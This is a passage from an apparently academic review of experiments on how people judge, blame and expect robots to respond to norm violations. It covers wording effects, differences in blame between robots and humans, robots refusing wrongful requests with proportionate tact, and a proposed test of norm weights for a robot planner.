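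Norm strength still matters in this example, since a porter who knocked someone over out of revenge would get the full 10.58. But a researcher who mixed accidents with deliberate violations could easily miss its effect. Suppose blame rises by exactly one point for every point of strength, and the strengths have a standard deviation of 2. If intentions, reasons and everything else add independent variation with a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between strength and blame is only

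$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2}} \approx .45$$

Experiments confirm that intention can affect people's moral judgments more than harm does. In the studies Malle reviews, people judged a harmful accident less harshly than a failed attempt to do the same harm, and a failed attempt less harshly than a successful one.

When a robot faces a norm conflict, the blame it gets depends on the norm it kept as well as the one it broke. A robot that interrupts a nurse to warn about a wet floor violates a norm intentionally and for a good reason, so it should get almost no blame, however strong the norm against interrupting is. To find out how much people mind interruptions themselves, researchers would have to ask about a robot that interrupts for no good reason.

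### "Permissible", "wrong" and "blameworthy"

The results could also depend on which judgment researchers ask for. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge 15 short stories using one of four adjectives. People were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The differences were small, and O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different wordings.

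Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, used seven different terms to ask 660 people about three dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice a person to save others. The differences between terms were again subtle. The legal status of the act affected answers for every term, but it affected judgments of impermissibility most. Words like "forbidden" may therefore make people think about the law more than a question about blame does.

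Malle thinks features of these studies may have hidden bigger differences. Participants judged acts that someone had already performed, whereas people usually ask whether an act is permissible before anyone does it. Participants also gave every answer on a rating scale, although people often treat "permissible" as a yes-or-no matter.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, found a clearer separation between judgments of permissibility, wrongness and blame in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants read about someone who could save several people by switching a train onto a track where it would kill one person. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of the people in another group should have called switching wrong, but 49% did. People also blamed a human more for making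 the sacrifice than for doing nothing, even though they generally considered the sacrifice permissible. A robot that avoided everything impermissible could still choose an action that people would blame more than the alternative.

Blame also depends more on luck than judgments of wrongness do. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which the same reckless act drew more blame when it caused severe harm than when it caused minor harm. Judgments of wrongness depended mainly on what the agent wanted and believed. A planner has to choose before the outcome is known, so wrongness may be the fairer test of its choices. But blame better predicts how people will treat the robot afterwards, so it would make sense to measure both.

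These wording experiments all predate the ten-term scale. They compare different judgments of the same act, so they can't show whether people assign more blame for violating norms with higher strength ratings.

Malle's review also contains a finding that seems to conflict with the idea of graded norms. In a billion-word collection of American English, "bad" is 216 times more common in phrases that express a degree, such as "pretty bad", than in phrases that don't. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5. This finding is compatible with graded norms if people express the strength of a norm by picking a different word, such as "forbidden" instead of "very unacceptable".

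### Blaming robots and blaming people

In the 2015 experiments, people expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence that people judge robots and humans differently, using three studies of a dilemma where doing nothing lets four people die. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for a human. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar judgments of robots in the United States and Japan.

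*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident, which suggests that people don't want robots simply to count lives.

People may hold robots and humans to the same norms and still blame them differently. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz drew this conclusion in *AI in the Sky* from three studies of a national security dilemma. Malle's review links the differences in blame to the justifications people grant humans and machines. For instance, people might forgive a nurse who froze in fear but not accept that excuse from a robot.

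The difference between humans and robots may be smaller outside such dilemmas. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that complied, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the last of the three studies, when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. People might therefore blame a hospital robot less for the same mistake if a nurse had made one too.

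Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner adds the same penalty whether the robot violates a norm by acting or by failing to act. If people blame robots more than humans for failing to act, a robot's duty to warn someone of danger may need a higher weight than a human nurse's would. Most of this evidence comes from life-and-death decisions, though, so it may not apply to minor norms such as saying good morning.

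### Matching the response to the violation

Some roboticists instead use the severity of a violation to choose how firmly a robot should respond to a person who asks it to do something wrong. Their experiments show whether people want robots to treat some violations as worse than others.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) reports an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke ("It's wrong!"). Everyone saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the harshness of each reply from 0 to 100, where 50 was ideal.

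The mild question suited the request for a hint, with a 95% credible interval for the average of 49.68 to 57.84. The rebuke was much too harsh for that request, and only this combination clearly made people like the robot less. For the wallet, the rebuke seemed about right and the question a little too soft, but the evidence for both was weak. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of politeness.

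They call their hypothesis one of proportionality, but an experiment with two requests can't test whether harshness should rise in proportion to severity. It can only show that the worse request calls for the harsher reply, which requires only an ordinal scale of severity.

Wen and Williams go further in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, where they propose a formula for choosing a reply. Leaving out an optional penalty for dishonesty, the value of a reply is

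$$U = \sum_i \Big( |S_a - S_i| - |S_a - S_c| \Big) - \sum_i I_i F$$

$S_a$ is the actual severity of the violation, $S_i$ is the severity that observer $i$ believes it has, and $S_c$ is the severity that the reply conveys. $F$ is the reply's threat to the violator's public image, and $I_i$ is how much the violator needs to look good to observer $i$.

Suppose a violation has a severity of 8 and the violator, who is the only observer, thinks it is a 3. A rebuke that conveys 8 corrects this belief by 5 points, and a polite question that conveys 5 corrects it by 2. If the robot subtracts the embarrassment each would cause, 4 for the rebuke and 0.5 for the question, the rebuke scores 1 and the question 1.5, so the robot asks the question. Doubling every severity changes only the unit, but the rebuke then scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the question 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the robot delivers the rebuke. Someone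 therefore has to decide how much embarrassment a point of severity is worth, and a conversion function for norm weights requires the same kind of decision.

Wen and Williams call their model naive and list several things it leaves out. Losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than losing it in front of 102, but losing it in front of 12 may be much worse than in front of two. Some embarrassment may help a violator learn. Victims might also prefer to speak for themselves, and a robot that steps in could make them look incompetent.

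In *"Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully"*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) tested three degrees of violation. In their videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman, and the cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The 97 participants rated how wrong the command was on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.73 for the empty cup, 5.38 for water and 6.55 for coffee.

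The average ratings rose as expected, but individual ratings varied a good deal around them. We can estimate from the standard deviations that the contents of the cup account for about 16% of the variation in the ratings, a correlation of about .4. The ratings for coffee were close to the top of the scale, so the real difference between water and coffee may be larger. Nobody rated the strength of the norms, and hot coffee does more harm than water, so this correlation doesn't estimate how well norm strength predicts wrongness.

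Participants then chose the refusal they preferred. The degree of violation didn't affect their choice. At every level, most people wanted the robot to give a moral reason, and they were split fairly evenly on whether it should also state its chance of failing at the task. These results don't show whether people care about proportionality, because Hanson and colleagues had already matched the wording of the moral reason to the violation, from "kind of wrong" for the empty cup to "really wrong" for the coffee. To test proportionality, they would have had to offer "really wrong" for the empty cup too.

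### A decisive test

A proper test of the weights would need one group of people to rate norm strength and another to assign blame, because someone who has just called an action "forbidden" may assign a lot of blame for that action just to be consistent. The first group would rate perhaps 40 hospital norms, ranging from manners to injury, on both the ten-term scale and a numerical one.

The second group would read stories about violations of the same norms and say how much blame the agent deserves. In every story, the agent knows what it is doing, has no good reason for the violation and could easily have avoided it. Half the group would read about a robot and half about a human, with the stories otherwise identical. Researchers should also ask participants whether the agent acted intentionally, since some will assume that the robot malfunctioned.

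Harm is harder to hold constant, since communities often demand a norm strongly because violating it does harm. Even if every story ended without damage, with the patient sleeping through the noise and the visitor jumping clear of the bed, readers would still think about what might have happened. Researchers could therefore have other people rate the likely harm of each violation, then compare norms whose violations are rated equally harmful but which differ in strength. Reading a patient's private notes and blocking a corridor might be such a pair.

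Noise would not be much of an excuse for a poor result. If individual ratings of a norm have a standard deviation of 2, and the norms' true strengths also have a standard deviation of 2, then averages of 50 ratings have a reliability of

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 2^2/50} \approx .98$$

If the blame ratings are of similar quality to the strength ratings, a correlation of .5 between average strength and average blame would reflect a real difference between strength and blame, not just noise in the ratings.

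A high correlation between rated strength and blame would be easy to get. Almost any sensible measure puts assault above whispering, and a few extreme norms can produce a correlation of .9 by themselves. Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation among norms about manners alone and among norms about injury alone. Even if those correlations are high, both ratings could understate how much worse injury is than rudeness, because both scales have a maximum.

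The test therefore also needs situations in which a robot has to break one of two norms. A third group would read descriptions of 60 such conflicts, which would vary in duration and risk. They would say what the robot should do and how much they would blame it for each choice. The researchers would use 20 of the conflicts to choose a conversion function, then publish its predictions for the other 40 before looking at the answers. Since people may blame robots more for not acting, the weaker norm should require action in some conflicts and restraint in others.

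The weights would have to predict people's choices better than a simpler rule, which is to always keep the stronger norm. If both methods predict the majority's choice in 34 of the 40 conflicts, the exact weights have added no accuracy beyond the ranking of the norms. The most informative conflicts would be those where the two methods disagree, such as a choice between making noise on a ward for an hour and being briefly rude to a doctor.

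The results would support the weights if breaking stronger norms drew more blame at equal levels of harm, for bad manners as well as injuries, and if one conversion function predicted the new conflicts better than the order of the norms alone. They would count against the weights if likely harm explained all the differences in blame, or if every kind of conflict needed its own conversion function. They would also count against using ratings of human behaviour for robots if people ranked the robot's violations in a different order from a human's.

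If people blamed a robot 20% more than a human for every norm violation, designers could multiply all its weights by 1.2 without changing its choices. But if people blamed it more only for failing to act, its duties to help would need higher weights relative to its prohibitions.

The weights might also predict what people want the robot to do but not how much they blame it afterwards. Designers could still use them in that case, because blame depends partly on luck and the robot has to choose before anyone knows the outcome.
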